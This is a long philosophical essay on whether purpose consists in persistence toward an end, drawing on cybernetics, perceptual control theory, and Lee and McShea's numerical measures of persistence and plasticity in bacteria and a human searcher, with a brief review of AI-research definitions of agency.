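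Neither torpedo has a goal under the version of Mayr's definition that requires an evolved program. If we also accept programs that people write, only the factory-made torpedo can have a goal, so two identical machines differ because of their histories. Bedau's answer depends less directly on origin. The accidental torpedo has no goal at first, because it benefits nobody and nobody intended it to, but it could acquire one if a navy found it and used it.

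Mayr and Bedau exclude the ball most firmly because they look beyond its motion, Mayr for a program and Bedau for a benefit. Someone who defines purpose as persistence, whatever a system's origins, can accept Ashby's view that the ball has a goal to a very small degree. Or they can require a separate connection between the disturbance and the correction, like the wire between a thermostat and its furnace. That would exclude the ball and include the accidental torpedo, but it would make purpose partly a matter of how a system is built.

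## Purposes that persistence misses

A definition of purpose loose enough to include a ball in a bowl may still leave out a knight looking for the Holy Grail. He clearly has a purpose, but if the Grail does not exist, he is never on a course toward it that he could be pushed off and return to.

The Harvard philosopher Israel Scheffler raised this objection in 1959. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, call it the problem of the missing goal-object and explain why it applies to any definition based on negative feedback. Rosenblueth and colleagues held that signals from the goal guide purposeful behaviour, but no signals can come from a goal that does not exist, such as the Grail or the philosopher's stone, the substance alchemists hoped would turn other metals into gold.

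Scheffler also objected that behaviour often fits too many goals. In his example, which Tugby retells, a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out. The crouch is consistent with wanting a mouse, but a cat that wanted a bird might crouch the same way.

Both objections apply to Braithwaite's account, which requires V, the set of circumstances that would lead to the goal, to have more than one member. If the knight's goal is the Grail, V has no members. If the cat's goal is a mouse, V includes every circumstance in which a mouse comes out within reach. If its goal is a bowl of cream, V includes every circumstance in which somebody puts one down nearby. By this definition, the knight therefore has no goal, and everything the cat would readily eat is one of its goals.

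### What the cat would have done

A defender of Braithwaite can say that if a mouse had come out, the cat would have chased it. Scheffler pointed out that the cat would have gone for the cream too. But suppose the cat wanders off when we block the mousehole or scrub away the smell of mice, and stays when we take the cream out of the house. Its crouching then depends on signs of a mouse and not on the cream. This kind of test, which owes something to Sommerhoff, rules out cream as a present goal, even though the cat would adopt that goal given the chance. We can't tell from this test whether the cat wants to eat a mouse or play with it. For that we would have to see what it does after catching one.

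Tugby adds a case in which the cat's owner would offer it salmon, which it prefers, as soon as a mouse appeared. The cat would then lose interest in the mouse, so it is false that it would catch a mouse if one appeared, even though it is crouching there in order to catch one. Tugby compares this with the philosopher C. B. Martin's example of a live wire connected to a machine that would cut off the power the instant a conductor touched it. The wire is live until it is touched, even though a live wire seems to be one from which current would flow on contact with a conductor, and no current would flow from this one.

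David Lewis suggested a repair for such cases, which we can adapt to the cat by asking what would happen if a mouse appeared and the cat kept its present inner state long enough to catch it. This handles the salmon example, where the salmon changes what the cat wants, but not the philosopher Douglas Ehring's example of a bird of prey that strikes badly and nearly always wounds its victims without killing them. The bird is trying to kill, and its inner state stays the same throughout, yet both what it does and what it would do suggest that its goal is to wound.

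Woodfield considered, on Braithwaite's behalf, a proviso that the behaviour would have reached the goal if there had been no obstacles. Tugby objects that nobody could list every possible obstacle. And if an obstacle is just whatever prevents the result, the proviso means only that the result would occur unless something prevented it.

Tugby therefore explores the idea that goal-directedness is a real power of the system, which it has whether or not it ever succeeds. What the system would do is then a symptom of this power, so persistence results from having a goal and is evidence of it. This fits the failures well, but it explains little until somebody can say what gives a particular system the power. Tolman's "determining adjustment" had the same weakness.

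### Powers and the inner reference level

Powers's answer was to put the goal inside the system. He developed it in the 1950s with a physicist and a clinical psychologist, and published it at length in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973). *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, a chapter of *The Things We Do*, explains his theory with a car's cruise control. When the driver presses a button, the device stores a signal for the current speed, say 65 miles an hour. This is its reference level, r. A sensor supplies a second signal, p, for the speed at each moment, and the device acts on the error

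e = r − p.

Like the steering engine, the device varies what it does to keep what it senses near the reference level. A driver can therefore predict when she will arrive but not how much fuel she will use. Powers thought animals and people work the same way, so he called behaviour the control of perception.

On this theory the knight needs no signal from the Grail. His reference level is the experience of holding it, his perception is of empty hands, and the difference makes him search. The theory also better explains the faulty thermostat, which seemed to have the wrong goal because it held a room at 27°C with the dial at 20°C. If its sensor reads seven degrees too low, the reference level r and the perception p are both 20, so the thermostat has the right goal but a false perception of the room's temperature.

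The Grail still differs from a speed of 65 miles an hour in a way that matters, because the knight cannot measure his progress toward it. As the car slows from 70 to 67, the device's error shrinks from 5 to 2. After ten years the knight still has nothing, just as on the first morning, and this doesn't help him decide whether to turn left or right. Powers could reply that control systems form a hierarchy, in which higher ones set the reference levels of lower ones. The wish for the Grail might lead the knight to look for a certain castle, and this might lead him to follow a certain road. He can make progress toward the castle, and if the river has flooded the ford, he will look for a bridge. He persists toward each of these smaller goals even though he cannot persist toward the Grail. They are all parts of one search because of a higher reference level, which nobody can infer from any single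 ride.

A forgery is a harder case. Suppose a dealer sells the knight a convincing fake, and the knight goes home satisfied. His perception now matches his reference level, leaving no error, so by the theory he has reached his goal. But he wanted the Grail, and he does not have it. Powers could say that the knight also wants the cup to be genuine, and that he would set out again if he learned the truth. That is probably right, but if he never learns the truth, no error arises. The theory can therefore explain why he stopped searching, but not why his purpose has failed.

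*A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* stresses that other people cannot set a person's reference levels directly, as they can with the machines engineers usually build. A driver can set the speed of her cruise control, but her passenger can only ask her to slow down, and she may speed up instead. Human reference levels seem to arise somewhere in the brain. This is one sense in which a goal can be a person's own. Unlike Jonas's sense, it does not depend on metabolism, but it is weaker, because a thermostat would meet it if an engineer sealed the dial inside and let another circuit set it.

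### Squaring the circle

The Grail might have existed, but some goals cannot be reached in any circumstances. In 1655 Thomas Hobbes published a method for constructing a square with the same area as a given circle. The mathematician John Wallis attacked it, and Hobbes spent much of the next twenty years defending his work and trying new methods. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that nobody can construct such a square with ruler and compasses.

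In 1984 Ehring used impossible goals to argue against Nagel. As Lee and McShea explain, Nagel required a goal-directed system to be able to adjust its variables until it found a combination that achieves the goal. No such combination existed for Hobbes, so by this requirement he could not have had the goal.

Asking what would have happened in other circumstances doesn't help, because Hobbes succeeds in none of them. On the usual theory of counterfactuals, a conditional is true whenever its "if" clause is impossible. So it is true that Hobbes would have found the construction he sought if it had existed, but the same is true of everyone else, including people who never looked for it.

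Powers's theory does better, because an error can exist even if nothing could remove it. But Hobbes's reference level is hard to identify. A thermostat compares its sensor's readings with a setting on the same scale. Hobbes could not have compared his drawings with a mental picture of a squared circle in the same way. If we use 355/113 for π, we can construct a square that is too large by less than one part in ten million, and no drawing would reveal the mistake. To want exact equality and reject that square, Hobbes had to understand a description of his goal, which a thermostat does not have to do.

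Tugby's account, which appeals to powers, is not clearly better. He admits that it may not accommodate impossible goals, since it is odd to say that something has the power to do what cannot be done.

### Giving up at the first obstacle

The philosopher Lowell Nissen described a man who wants to unlock a door but would give up if the lock looked intimidating, and another who means to lift a heavy weight but would pull a muscle as soon as he tried. Both men have goals that they would not persist in pursuing.

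Someone who defines purpose by persistence can reply that the first man is slightly persistent. He would walk round a chair between him and the door, and he would pick up the key if he dropped it. That may be enough in his case. But if even a chair or a drop of rain would have made him turn back, we might begin to doubt whether he intended to open the door or only liked the idea. This suggests that some readiness to overcome difficulties is part of having an intention. It is unclear how much readiness is needed, though, and a person who drops a plan at the first difficulty has often had a real plan until then.

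A different reply, based on Powers's theory, is that the sight of the lock might make another control system, perhaps one for avoiding embarrassment, withdraw the reference level that was taking the man to the door. He would have corrected for disturbances as long as that reference level lasted. He would then have lost the goal rather than held it weakly, just as switching off a thermostat doesn't show that it had little tenacity.

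This reply is empty if the only evidence that the man has lost his goal is that he has stopped. It would then be true by definition that anything persists for as long as it has the goal. We therefore need another way to find out his reference level. An engineer can measure the signal stored in the cruise control, and we can ask the man or discover that he had a key cut that morning. But this evidence could convince us of his purpose even if we knew that he would have fled from the lock. If so, persistence is a sign of purpose that is sometimes absent, as fever is in some infections.

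### Whether a reference level is a representation

If a system's goal is a reference level, its behaviour alone does not determine its purpose. An accurate thermostat set to 27°C and one set to 20°C whose sensor reads seven degrees low both hold a room at 27°C and respond in the same way to every draught. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's method, which considers only input and output, would not distinguish them, but in Powers's theory they have different goals.

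In *Teleology* (1976), Woodfield explained the central cases of purposive behaviour by an agent's desire for an end and belief that the behaviour will help achieve it. He extended the idea to inner states that resemble desires. This account easily covers the knight and Hobbes, since people can want what does not exist or cannot be done. Persistence is then an effect of the desire. But Tugby doubts that simple goal-directed systems can literally represent their goals internally. So it matters whether a reference level is a representation or just a cause, like the weight on a pressure cooker's valve.

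Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, proposes a test for this. It applies to directive states, which shape what a system does, rather than to states that carry information about the world. Many directive states are only triggers. When a motor neuron in the spinal cord fires, it makes a muscle contract, but describing this as a command to contract adds nothing. By contrast, a state of the premotor cortex, a region of the brain that prepares movements, can lead a monkey to grasp an object with different fingers and from different starting positions. On Ward's account, a directive state is a representation if and only if it makes a specific contribution to bringing about an outcome and could do so through different behaviours. It need not ever use more than one of them. Someone who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner could go to a shop, ask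 a neighbour or look in the garden, and her intention qualifies even if she always goes to the shop.

The heart fails Ward's test because it can circulate nutrients only by contracting. The angle of the arms on Watt's governor also fails, because it moves the steam valve through one fixed set of links. But the governor's reference level is whatever determines the speed at which the engine settles, not the angle of the arms. The stored signal in a cruise control is more likely to pass, because it can produce a speed of 65 miles an hour with the throttle wide open on a hill or nearly closed on the way down.

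It is hard to say whether these are different behaviours or different amounts of one behaviour. Ward recognises that, without a limit on how finely we divide behaviour, a heart beating 80 times a minute could count as behaving differently from one beating 90 times. She suggests that the purpose of the explanation might set that limit, or that two behaviours might count as different only if the system receiving the representation treats them as different. On the first suggestion, whether the cruise control represents a speed would depend on our interests. The second is more promising, but she says it still needs working out and may be circular.

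Ward's criterion also brings back something very like plasticity. On this criterion, an inner state represents grasping because it would lead to grasping by different means as circumstances changed. Ward applies to a state inside the system much the same requirement that Braithwaite applied to behaviour. The move from behaviour to representation therefore keeps the cybernetic idea but uses it more narrowly, to identify what an inner state is for.

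The original problem of impossible goals therefore also returns. No state of Hobbes's brain could help bring about a squared circle, by one route or by many. Taken literally, Ward's criterion implies that his intention did not represent that outcome, although she counts intentions among the clearest directive representations. We could say that he formed the idea of a squared circle from those of squares, circles and equality, each of which he could use successfully elsewhere. That seems right, but it relies on a theory of how people combine ideas, which a thermostat doesn't do.

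### Markers for when to start and stop

Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, begin instead with the fact that goal-directed action can go wrong. It can start too late, go on too long or aim at the wrong thing. As Barandiaran and Rama also point out, we can describe behaviour as faulty or mistaken, but we do not describe the movements of planets that way. Hill and colleagues want to say what goal-directedness is without first deciding what mechanism produces it, so they do not require a desire, a genetic program or an inner representation.

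One of Hill and colleagues' main examples is blood clotting. The goal is to prevent a dangerous loss of blood, but platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, have no receptor for injuries. They respond to GPO, a short repeated sequence of three amino acids in the protein collagen. A wound exposes collagen to the blood, so GPO is normally a reliable sign of injury. Hill and colleagues call GPO a marker, which is something an organism can use to achieve its goal because it is a feature of the thing the action is directed toward, or is regularly associated with it, though distinct from it.

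Platelets can respond quickly to the GPO sequence because it is always the same, even though injuries vary widely. Because they rely on this sequence, they can also respond when there is no injury. If a fatty deposit in an artery exposes GPO, the platelets may form a clot that blocks the artery.

Mistakes of this kind provide an answer to an objection that Mohan Matthen and Edwin Levy made to Nagel in 1984. In an autoimmune disease, the immune system attacks the body's own cells, sometimes for years. If its goal is whatever it persistently brings about, its goal is to destroy the body. Hill and colleagues reply that the goal is still to destroy infectious agents. The attack is misdirected because the system cannot distinguish the markers on some body cells from markers of infection. We can treat Scheffler's difficulty about multiple goals the same way in the case of a frog that snaps at small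 dark dots, by taking the dots as markers and food as the goal.

Animals also use markers to determine when to stop, and here the contrast with persistence is sharpest. The goal of eating is to supply the tissues with nutrients, but many take several hours to get there. Suppose an animal needs 600 grams of food and eats 30 grams a minute, so it has eaten enough after 20 minutes. If food takes three hours to reach the tissues, and the animal stops only when 600 grams have arrived, it will eat for 200 minutes and consume 6 kilograms. An animal that could not be distracted from its meal for all that time would be extremely persistent and would seriously harm itself.

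Real mammals stop eating much sooner, because hormones and the stretching of the stomach and small intestine signal that enough food is on its way. Clots also have to stop growing, or they would block the vessels they repair. Testing only how well a system resists disturbance leaves out whether it stops when it should.

Cybernetics can explain stopping. A thermostat turns the furnace off as well as on, and Hill and colleagues accept that the control of eating looks like a standard case of feedback. They add that stopping may not require feedback, since clotting seems unlikely to stop because something has measured whether the bleeding is under control. Their disagreement with Powers would be about what the goal is. Doctors sometimes put an inflated balloon in a patient's stomach so that he feels full after a small meal. Powers would say that the patient's perception has reached its reference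 level, while Hill and colleagues would say that a marker for food is present without the food, and that stopping would be a mistake if he were starving.

We can call it a mistake only if we already know that the goal is nutrition and not a stretched stomach. Hill and colleagues assume that animals have survival goals, and they judge an action by how well the organism does as a result. This is reasonable for eating and clotting, but it brings them close to Bedau's view that goals depend on benefit, and they offer little argument for that view. Their definition of a marker also doesn't help with the Grail, since nothing can be regularly associated with a thing that has never existed.

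For some activities, the result comes too late to guide the work. A bird must decide that its nest is finished before it can see whether its chicks survive, so Hill and colleagues argue that it must build to an internal standard. They predict that female zebra finches use such a standard when they alter nests made from material that males have brought, but nobody has yet tested this. There is better evidence for an internal standard in song. A young male zebra finch practises his father's song thousands of times, and certain neurons that release dopamine, a chemical involved in reward, become more active as his attempts get closer to it. This standard resembles one of Powers's reference levels, and the bird can approach it without any outside reward.

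Hill and colleagues' criteria apply to stopping too early as well as too late. The tenacity of the man who turned away from the intimidating lock was equally low whether or not he was right to stop. He stopped too early if he could have opened it in a minute, but at the right time if it would have taken him all night and he had a train to catch.

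## Measuring persistence: what degrees of tenacity show

Calling the tenacity of the man at the door low places it on a scale. Sommerhoff had ranked systems by the range of circumstances they could match, but that range can seldom be expressed as a number. In 2020 Lee and McShea proposed two numerical measures, one for persistence and one for plasticity, and tried them on bacteria and on a person. They began with systems that nearly everyone agrees are goal-directed and left the definition of goal-directedness for later. They hoped that measuring these systems would help philosophers see what goal-directedness is.

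### Counting moves toward the goal

Suppose the noise of passing whales draws a homing torpedo away from a ship, and the torpedo turns back once the whales have gone. Lee and McShea use this as an example of persistence. To measure it, they count the torpedo's moves from every position, whatever brought it there, and ask only whether each move is toward the ship.

If a system makes N moves and G of them bring it closer to the goal, then G/N is its share of good moves. Something that moved at random would make some good moves too, so the measure has to correct for chance. Let R be the probability that a random move is good. Persistence is then

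P = (G/N − R)/(1 − R).

An ant walks along a long wire with sugar at one end. A step toward the sugar is good, and a random step has an even chance of being good, so R is 0.5. If 7 of the ant's 10 steps are good, its persistence is (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.4. An ant that aims 40 per cent of its steps at the sugar and takes the rest at random gets the same score on average, because half of the random steps are also good. Persistence is 1 if every step is good and about 0 if the ant moves only at random.

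The chance rate, R, depends on the surroundings. Lee and McShea imagine something that can move only along the lines of a square grid. From most places in the middle, two of its four possible moves bring it closer to the goal. In the same row as the goal, only one of the four does, so R is 0.25. An ant that made 7 good moves out of 10 from there would score 0.6, because luck is less likely to produce that record there than in the middle. In a corner, every available move may bring it closer, which makes R equal to 1 and leaves the formula undefined.

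This measure of persistence does not capture tenacity, because the formula includes neither the size of a disturbance nor how long a system keeps trying. An ant that gives up after a minute and one that searches all day could both score 0.4 for the moves they made. Lee and McShea suggest that "stick-to-it-iveness", the consistency of persistence over time, might be a further component of goal-directedness, but they offer no measure of it. To measure tenacity, an experimenter would have to make a disturbance stronger or longer, perhaps by running water against a swimming bacterium, and find the point at which the bacterium's persistence fell to zero.

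### Comparing the path with a straight line

Braithwaite and Nagel treated plasticity as a matter of whether a system can reach its goal from different starting points. Lee and McShea point out that on a line or a flat surface even a random walker gets to any given place eventually, unless something blocks or repels it. So they ask instead how much longer the path becomes when the system starts further away. They plot the median length of the path against the starting distance, fit a straight line and take its slope, S. Plasticity is

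Q = 1/S.

If an ant typically walks 20 centimetres to reach sugar 10 centimetres away, 40 to reach sugar 20 away and 60 to reach sugar 30 away, the slope is 2 and the ant's plasticity is 0.5. An ant that always went straight to the sugar would have a plasticity of 1. Plasticity is thus measured against a perfect route, whereas persistence is measured against chance. Random walks cannot be the standard for plasticity because their lengths vary too much to have a stable relation to the starting distance.

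Persistence and plasticity can differ widely because persistence counts whether a move is good but ignores how good it is. Lee and McShea illustrate this with two people. One always has the goal in mind but approaches it in fine zigzags, while the other mostly wanders and occasionally makes a burst of progress. Suppose an ant zigzags so widely that each one-centimetre step brings it only about a millimetre closer to the sugar. Every step is good, so its persistence is 1, but its path is ten times as long as necessary, so its plasticity is 0.1. For every metre it has to cover, another ant takes a hundred one-millimetre steps, half of them backwards, and then dashes a metre straight toward the sugar. If the dash counts as one move, 51 of its 101 moves are good, which gives a persistence of 0.01. Its path is only a tenth longer than necessary, so its plasticity is 0.91.

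### Bacteria in a channel

For their first trial, Lee and McShea used recordings of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from Remy Colin and Victor Sourjik at the Max Planck Institute for Terrestrial Microbiology. The bacteria swam in a narrow channel between two reservoirs. One contained a high concentration of MeAsp, a chemical that attracts them, and the other none, so the concentration rose steadily along the channel. A camera recorded the bacteria's positions on a scale from 0 at the concentrated end to 1,022 at the other.

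Lee and McShea ignored sideways movement and discarded tracks that lasted less than two seconds. They compared each bacterium's position every half-second and called a move good if it led toward the higher concentration. They divided the channel into ten bands 100 units wide and one 22 units wide, so that conditions within each band were nearly the same. Nothing along the channel favoured either direction, so they set R at 0.5.

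In the nine bands between 100 and 1,000, persistence ranged from 0.03 to 0.05. Across all nine, 121,824 of the 234,228 moves (52%) were good, which gives a persistence of 0.04. Someone watching one bacterium for a minute would have had little chance of working out which way it was meant to go.

The bias is small but probably real. On each of the three days of recording, more than half the moves were good in all nine of these bands. The two end bands gave different results, about zero at the concentrated end and 0.16 at the other. Lee and McShea attribute this to the camera, because a bacterium that swam out of view near one end left a short track, and they had discarded the short tracks.

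Plasticity was much higher. Lee and McShea drew an imaginary finishing line at 300 and selected the bacteria that reached it after starting within 100 units of it, on the side with less MeAsp. The slope was 1.40, which gives a plasticity of 0.71. With the line at 100 instead, the slope was 1.99 and the plasticity 0.50.

These figures are less secure than those for persistence because they include only the bacteria that arrived while the camera was following them. There is reason to think this biased the slope, although Lee and McShea, who acknowledge the limitation, see none. Suppose we watch a random walker for 20 steps, starting 10 steps from a finishing line. We leave it out unless it arrives, in which case its path is at most twice as long as necessary. Counting only arrivals therefore makes the walker look fairly direct even though it has no tendency to approach the line.

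### Why the bacteria score so low

*E. coli* has a persistence of only 0.04, even though it is a standard example of a goal-seeking organism. Its persistence is low because each tumble points it in a random direction, so many of its half-second moves go the wrong way.

A small bias still adds up over many moves. Suppose all the moves are equally long and independent of one another. After N moves, a bacterium with a persistence of 0.04 will on average be 0.04N moves closer to the concentrated end, while chance will typically have shifted it by about √N moves in either direction. After 25 moves, the bias accounts for 1 move and chance for about 5, so the bias is hard to detect. After 625 moves, or about five minutes, each accounts for about 25. After 10,000 moves, which take less than an hour and a half, the bias accounts for 400 moves and chance for only about 100. In a long enough channel,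 the bacterium would almost certainly have moved a long way up the gradient by then.

The score also depends on how long a "move" lasts. If Lee and McShea had compared positions every five minutes instead of every half-second, the same assumptions would have given about 84 good moves in 100 and a persistence of 0.68, even though the bacterium's behavior would have been exactly the same. So 0.04 describes how *E. coli* fares over half-seconds in one gradient of one chemical, not a fixed trait of the bacterium, and a steeper gradient might well change it too.

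The score also doesn't identify the goal. Lee and McShea had to decide beforehand that the bacteria were heading for the concentrated end. If they had named the other end, the same recordings would have given a persistence of −0.04. The count of good moves is also the same whether the bacteria's goal was MeAsp or food. *E. coli* cannot feed on MeAsp, but the chemical resembles aspartate, an amino acid that the bacteria can use, so in Hill and colleagues' terms they were probably following a marker of food where there was no food.

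### A finger looking for heat

In their other trial, Lee and McShea put a heat source under a metal plate and asked a man to find it with one finger. He always started at the centre of a 17-by-9-point grid drawn on the plate and moved along the lines from point to point, about 2.5 centimetres at a time, until he reached the source. They repeated this 40 times with the source in different places. On average, he first felt the warmth 3.9 grid units (about 10 centimetres) from the source.

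The grid and its edges limited his moves, so Lee and McShea calculated R for each position he had moved from and averaged the values for each distance. Between 1 and 2 units from the source, for example, 89 of his 136 moves were good (65.4 per cent), while about 38 per cent of a random walker's moves would have been good. His persistence there was (0.654 − 0.379)/(1 − 0.379), or 0.44.

The table combines their counts into wider bands.

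| | Good moves | Good moves expected by chance | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria, middle of the channel | 121,824 of 234,228 (52%) | 50% | 0.04 |
| Man, 1 to 4 units from the heat | 275 of 410 (67%) | 42% | 0.43 |
| Man, 4 to 12 units from the heat | 267 of 469 (57%) | 47% | 0.19 |

He made too few moves beyond 12 units for the scores there to mean much. For example, his persistence between 16 and 17 units away was a perfect 1, but that score was based on two moves.

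His persistence more than doubled when he came close enough to feel the heat, although he presumably wanted to find the source just as much before. The warmth gave him information he had lacked. Lee and McShea describe a similar case, in which a blindfolded person searches a field for a pizza and cannot smell it from more than 10 metres away. Beyond that distance, her persistence is zero however hungry she is.

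Even the 0.19 may not show that he could sense anything at a distance. He could see the edges of the plate and tended to turn away from them toward parts he had not tried, which brought him closer to the source more often than R allows for. Searching this way is sensible and is itself a sign of purpose, but it counts as a source of error in this measure because it depends on where the edges are, not where the heat is.

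The man's plasticity was 0.18, with a slope of 5.67, so each extra unit of starting distance added between five and six steps to his path. The score is low partly because Lee and McShea measured the starting distance in a straight line but the path in steps along the grid. If the source was 4 units across and 4 units up, he needed at least 8 steps to cover a distance of 5.7 units, so he could not have scored above 0.71 on that run. Most of the shortfall probably comes from his wandering before he felt any heat.

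### What the scores leave undecided

The bacteria thus had low persistence and fairly high plasticity, and the man had the reverse. Lee and McShea take this as a sign that goal-directedness has at least two partly independent components, as intelligence may have several. The comparison supports this only weakly, because the two experiments differed in almost everything and the plasticity measure excluded failures only for the bacteria. The example of the two people supports it better, because it shows that the measures can differ even under the same conditions.

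Lee and McShea warn against comparing the species because goal-directedness, like fitness, depends on an organism and its environment together. They note that a person in a channel of MeAsp would be worried about drowning. It makes more sense to compare similar systems in the same setting, such as two related species of migrating bird, two generations of floor-sweeping robot, or one person when fresh and when tired.

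They also warn that the scores cannot be used to decide what counts as goal-directed. They set no threshold above which a system has a goal, although they allow that someone might find one. The ball in the bowl shows how hard that would be. If we fill the bowl with syrup, every move takes the ball closer to the bottom by the shortest possible path, so it scores 1 on both measures. In an empty bowl, the same ball swings back and forth and spends nearly as much time moving away from the bottom as toward it, so its persistence is close to zero. No threshold could exclude the ball in syrup without also excluding everything else, including *E. coli*, which scores 0.04.

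This is awkward for anyone who thinks that persistence constitutes purpose, and so that more persistence means more purpose. By this measure, the bacterium would have hardly any purpose and the ball in syrup would have the maximum. A defender could reply that this measures the wrong thing, and that tenacity should depend on the size and variety of the disturbances a system can overcome. That may be right, but it would require a different measure, and the example of the boulder in the valley already shows that the size of the disturbance is not enough.

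The results fit better with the view that persistence is evidence, because weak persistence can still be strong evidence if we observe enough of it. How strongly something tends toward an end is separate from how sure we can be that it does. Suppose we want to know whether a bacterium makes good moves 52% of the time or moves at random, so that half its moves are good. If it makes 52 good moves in its first 100, that result is only about 1.08 times as likely on the first hypothesis as on the second, so we have learned almost nothing. If it makes 5,200 good moves in 10,000, the ratio is about 3,000, assuming the moves are independent.

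But this is evidence of a tendency, which may have causes other than purpose. Dead bacteria would also score above zero if a slow current carried them up the channel. Lee and McShea's formula can use R to subtract the current's effect, but only if someone already knows the current is there and does not count it as part of what the bacteria are doing.

### Later formal definitions

AI researchers have since proposed definitions with a similar structure. In 2020 Alex Flint defined an optimising system as one that, like the ball in the bowl, moves predictably toward a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, its basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way.

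Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, objected that this leaves open which part of the system is the agent. They defined agents as systems that would change their policy, or rule for acting, if their actions had different effects. A mouse heads away from the cheese if it knows that the ice will usually make it slip the wrong way. A rock blocking a pipe does not adapt if the pipe is wider. Nor does a thermostat adapt if someone makes its heater cool the room. Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it, because its designers would have built it differently if the heater had that effect. Ashby's homeostat seems to qualify on its own, since it found a new setting after he reversed a connection.

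*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how much better we can predict a system's choices if we assume it pursues a given goal than if we assume it chooses at random. With two options, the maximum score is about 0.69. A mouse that goes toward the cheese 80 times in 100 scores 0.19. It would score 0.0008 at the bacteria's rate of 52 in 100. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) replies that such a score is not objective, because it measures only how well a model fits a system.

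*Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (Cool, Hartl and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on Lenia, a computer simulation in which some patterns keep their shape while travelling across a grid. The researchers blocked the information from parts of the grid, then measured how long a pattern took to regain its shape, how distorted it became and how far it turned. Three of the four patterns tended to turn away from blocked regions, although nobody had designed them to. Large turns occurred only after long, distorted recoveries, and the blocks that caused these turns were close to places where a block destroyed the pattern.

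## Whether tenacity is the test of purpose or an effect of having one's own ends

When a Lenia pattern regains its shape after a disturbance, it also avoids breaking up. If we define purpose as persistence toward an end, we might say that the pattern has the purpose of keeping its shape, because it keeps returning to that shape. We might also guess at the cause of this persistence, and say that the pattern returns because it has something to lose.

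### Two claims about persistence

Stated generally, the two claims are:

- A: To have a purpose is to persist toward an end.
- B: Systems whose ends are their own persist more because of it.

Tugby states precisely the systems view that A relies on. A system is goal-directed if and only if its behaviour is plastic and persistent with respect to some outcome. It is persistent if, within some range of disturbances, it makes compensating changes that keep it on a causal path to the outcome. A disturbance is anything that would have prevented the outcome if the system had not made those changes. None of these terms refers to a mind, a maker or a history. A adds that a system needs nothing more than goal-directedness in this sense to have a purpose.

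Because A requires compensating changes, it avoids the absurd result that death is a goal of living things. Barandiaran and Rama point out that if a goal were whatever state a system ends up in, no agent could fail, and the main goal of every living thing would be to die. Death does have the plasticity of a goal, since living things reach it from many starting points and by many routes. But it lacks the persistence, because when a doctor cures a man's pneumonia, nothing in the man's body compensates for the cure and puts him back on course to die that week.

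According to B, a system whose end arises from its own precarious self-maintenance is more tenacious than one that pursues a similar end for somebody else, and it is more tenacious because the end is its own.

If purpose is defined as persistence toward an end under disturbance, then real purpose cannot cause tenacity, because that would mean persisting causes persisting. The view that tenacity is an effect of having one's own ends can then only be the empirical claim that systems which maintain themselves persist more than others because they maintain themselves. Someone who accepts the definition can find this claim true or false. A follower of Jonas, who rejects the definition, can put the same claim differently and say that real purpose makes a system tenacious. The same experiment would settle the claim for both of them, so measuring which systems persist more cannot show whether the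 definition is right.

A torpedo's disposition to follow ships may help to cause a particular turn, whether the end is the torpedo's own or the navy's. So it does not help B to say that purpose is a disposition to persist and that a disposition can cause the behaviour that displays it.

### Whether "it has that purpose" explains anything

Suppose that a ship turns, a torpedo turns after it, and a sailor asks why. If A is right, answering that the torpedo's purpose is to hit the ship tells the sailor only that it turned because it is disposed to turn when the ship does. Molière made fun of such answers in *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), where a candidate for a medical degree explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to cause sleep.

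A can survive this objection if the mechanism explains the behavior and the word "purpose" only classifies it. The torpedo's microphones pick up the propellers more loudly on the left, and the difference moves the rudder. This explains the turn without mentioning a purpose. Calling the turn purposeful does not name its cause, but it usefully distinguishes the turn from one produced by a current pushing the torpedo to the left or by clockwork moving its rudder at a preset moment. Once the sailor knows that the torpedo's purpose is to hit the ship, he can rule out both and predict that the torpedo will follow if the ship turns again.

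Rosenblueth and colleagues similarly wrote that purposefulness, as they defined it, is "quite independent of causality". They saw causality as a one-way relationship in which one thing depends on another, whereas teleology concerns behaviour. They therefore did not offer "purpose" as the name of a cause, so the objection that it explains nothing does not count against their definition.

Hill and colleagues do not accept A, since they define goal-directedness by the possibility of mistakes, but they give two good reasons for keeping what is to be explained separate from its explanation. We cannot judge whether a proposed mechanism explains something unless we know what needs explaining. And if a definition includes a mechanism, it may settle in advance a question that experiments should answer. Genes direct the song of some bird species, while in others the young have to learn it. If we defined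 goal-directed behaviour as requiring a genetic program, we would exclude learned song before studying it. For the same reason, Hill and colleagues distinguish being goal-directed from having a goal, which may require a particular inner state.

Barandiaran and Rama want a goal to explain more than this, and they compare it to a slope. If somebody tilts the surface under a resting ball, the ball starts to roll. From then on we can predict its path from the slope, its momentum and the friction, and the event that tilted the surface no longer matters. They think a goal likewise shapes behaviour without being an event that triggers it. An agent also changes the slope as it acts, as a ball would if it rolled over an elastic blanket. The comparison gives "because it has that goal" some content, provided that we can describe the slope without relying on the path. If we infer the slope only from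 the path, the explanation is again as empty as the dormitive virtue.

The circularity objection therefore does not refute A, but the reply has a drawback. When we ask a woman why she is crossing the road and she says she wants a drink, we take her to be telling us what is moving her, not only what kind of movement it is. If "purpose" only classifies movements, A leaves out much of what we want to know when we ask people about their purposes.

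### Why more tenacity need not be more purpose

A yes-or-no test can use a quantity that comes in degrees. In many countries people become adults at 18. Age comes in degrees, but in law a woman of 60 is no more an adult than a woman of 30. We can state A in the same way:

S has the purpose E if and only if T(S, E) ≥ θ,

where T(S, E) is the tenacity with which the system S pursues the end E, and θ is a threshold. A system that scores 2θ and one that scores 10θ both have the purpose, and the system with the higher score is harder to stop. More tenacity would be more purpose only if we added that purpose itself comes in degrees and rises with T, which A does not require.

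Tugby cites an account of dispositions of this form by the philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman. They hold that a thing is disposed to do something in certain conditions if it would do so in a suitable proportion of cases. A cat could then have the goal of catching a mouse even if a dish of salmon would occasionally distract it. "Suitable" leaves the threshold open, as θ does above, and no threshold of tenacity alone excludes a ball in syrup. So A still needs a condition on how the correction comes about.

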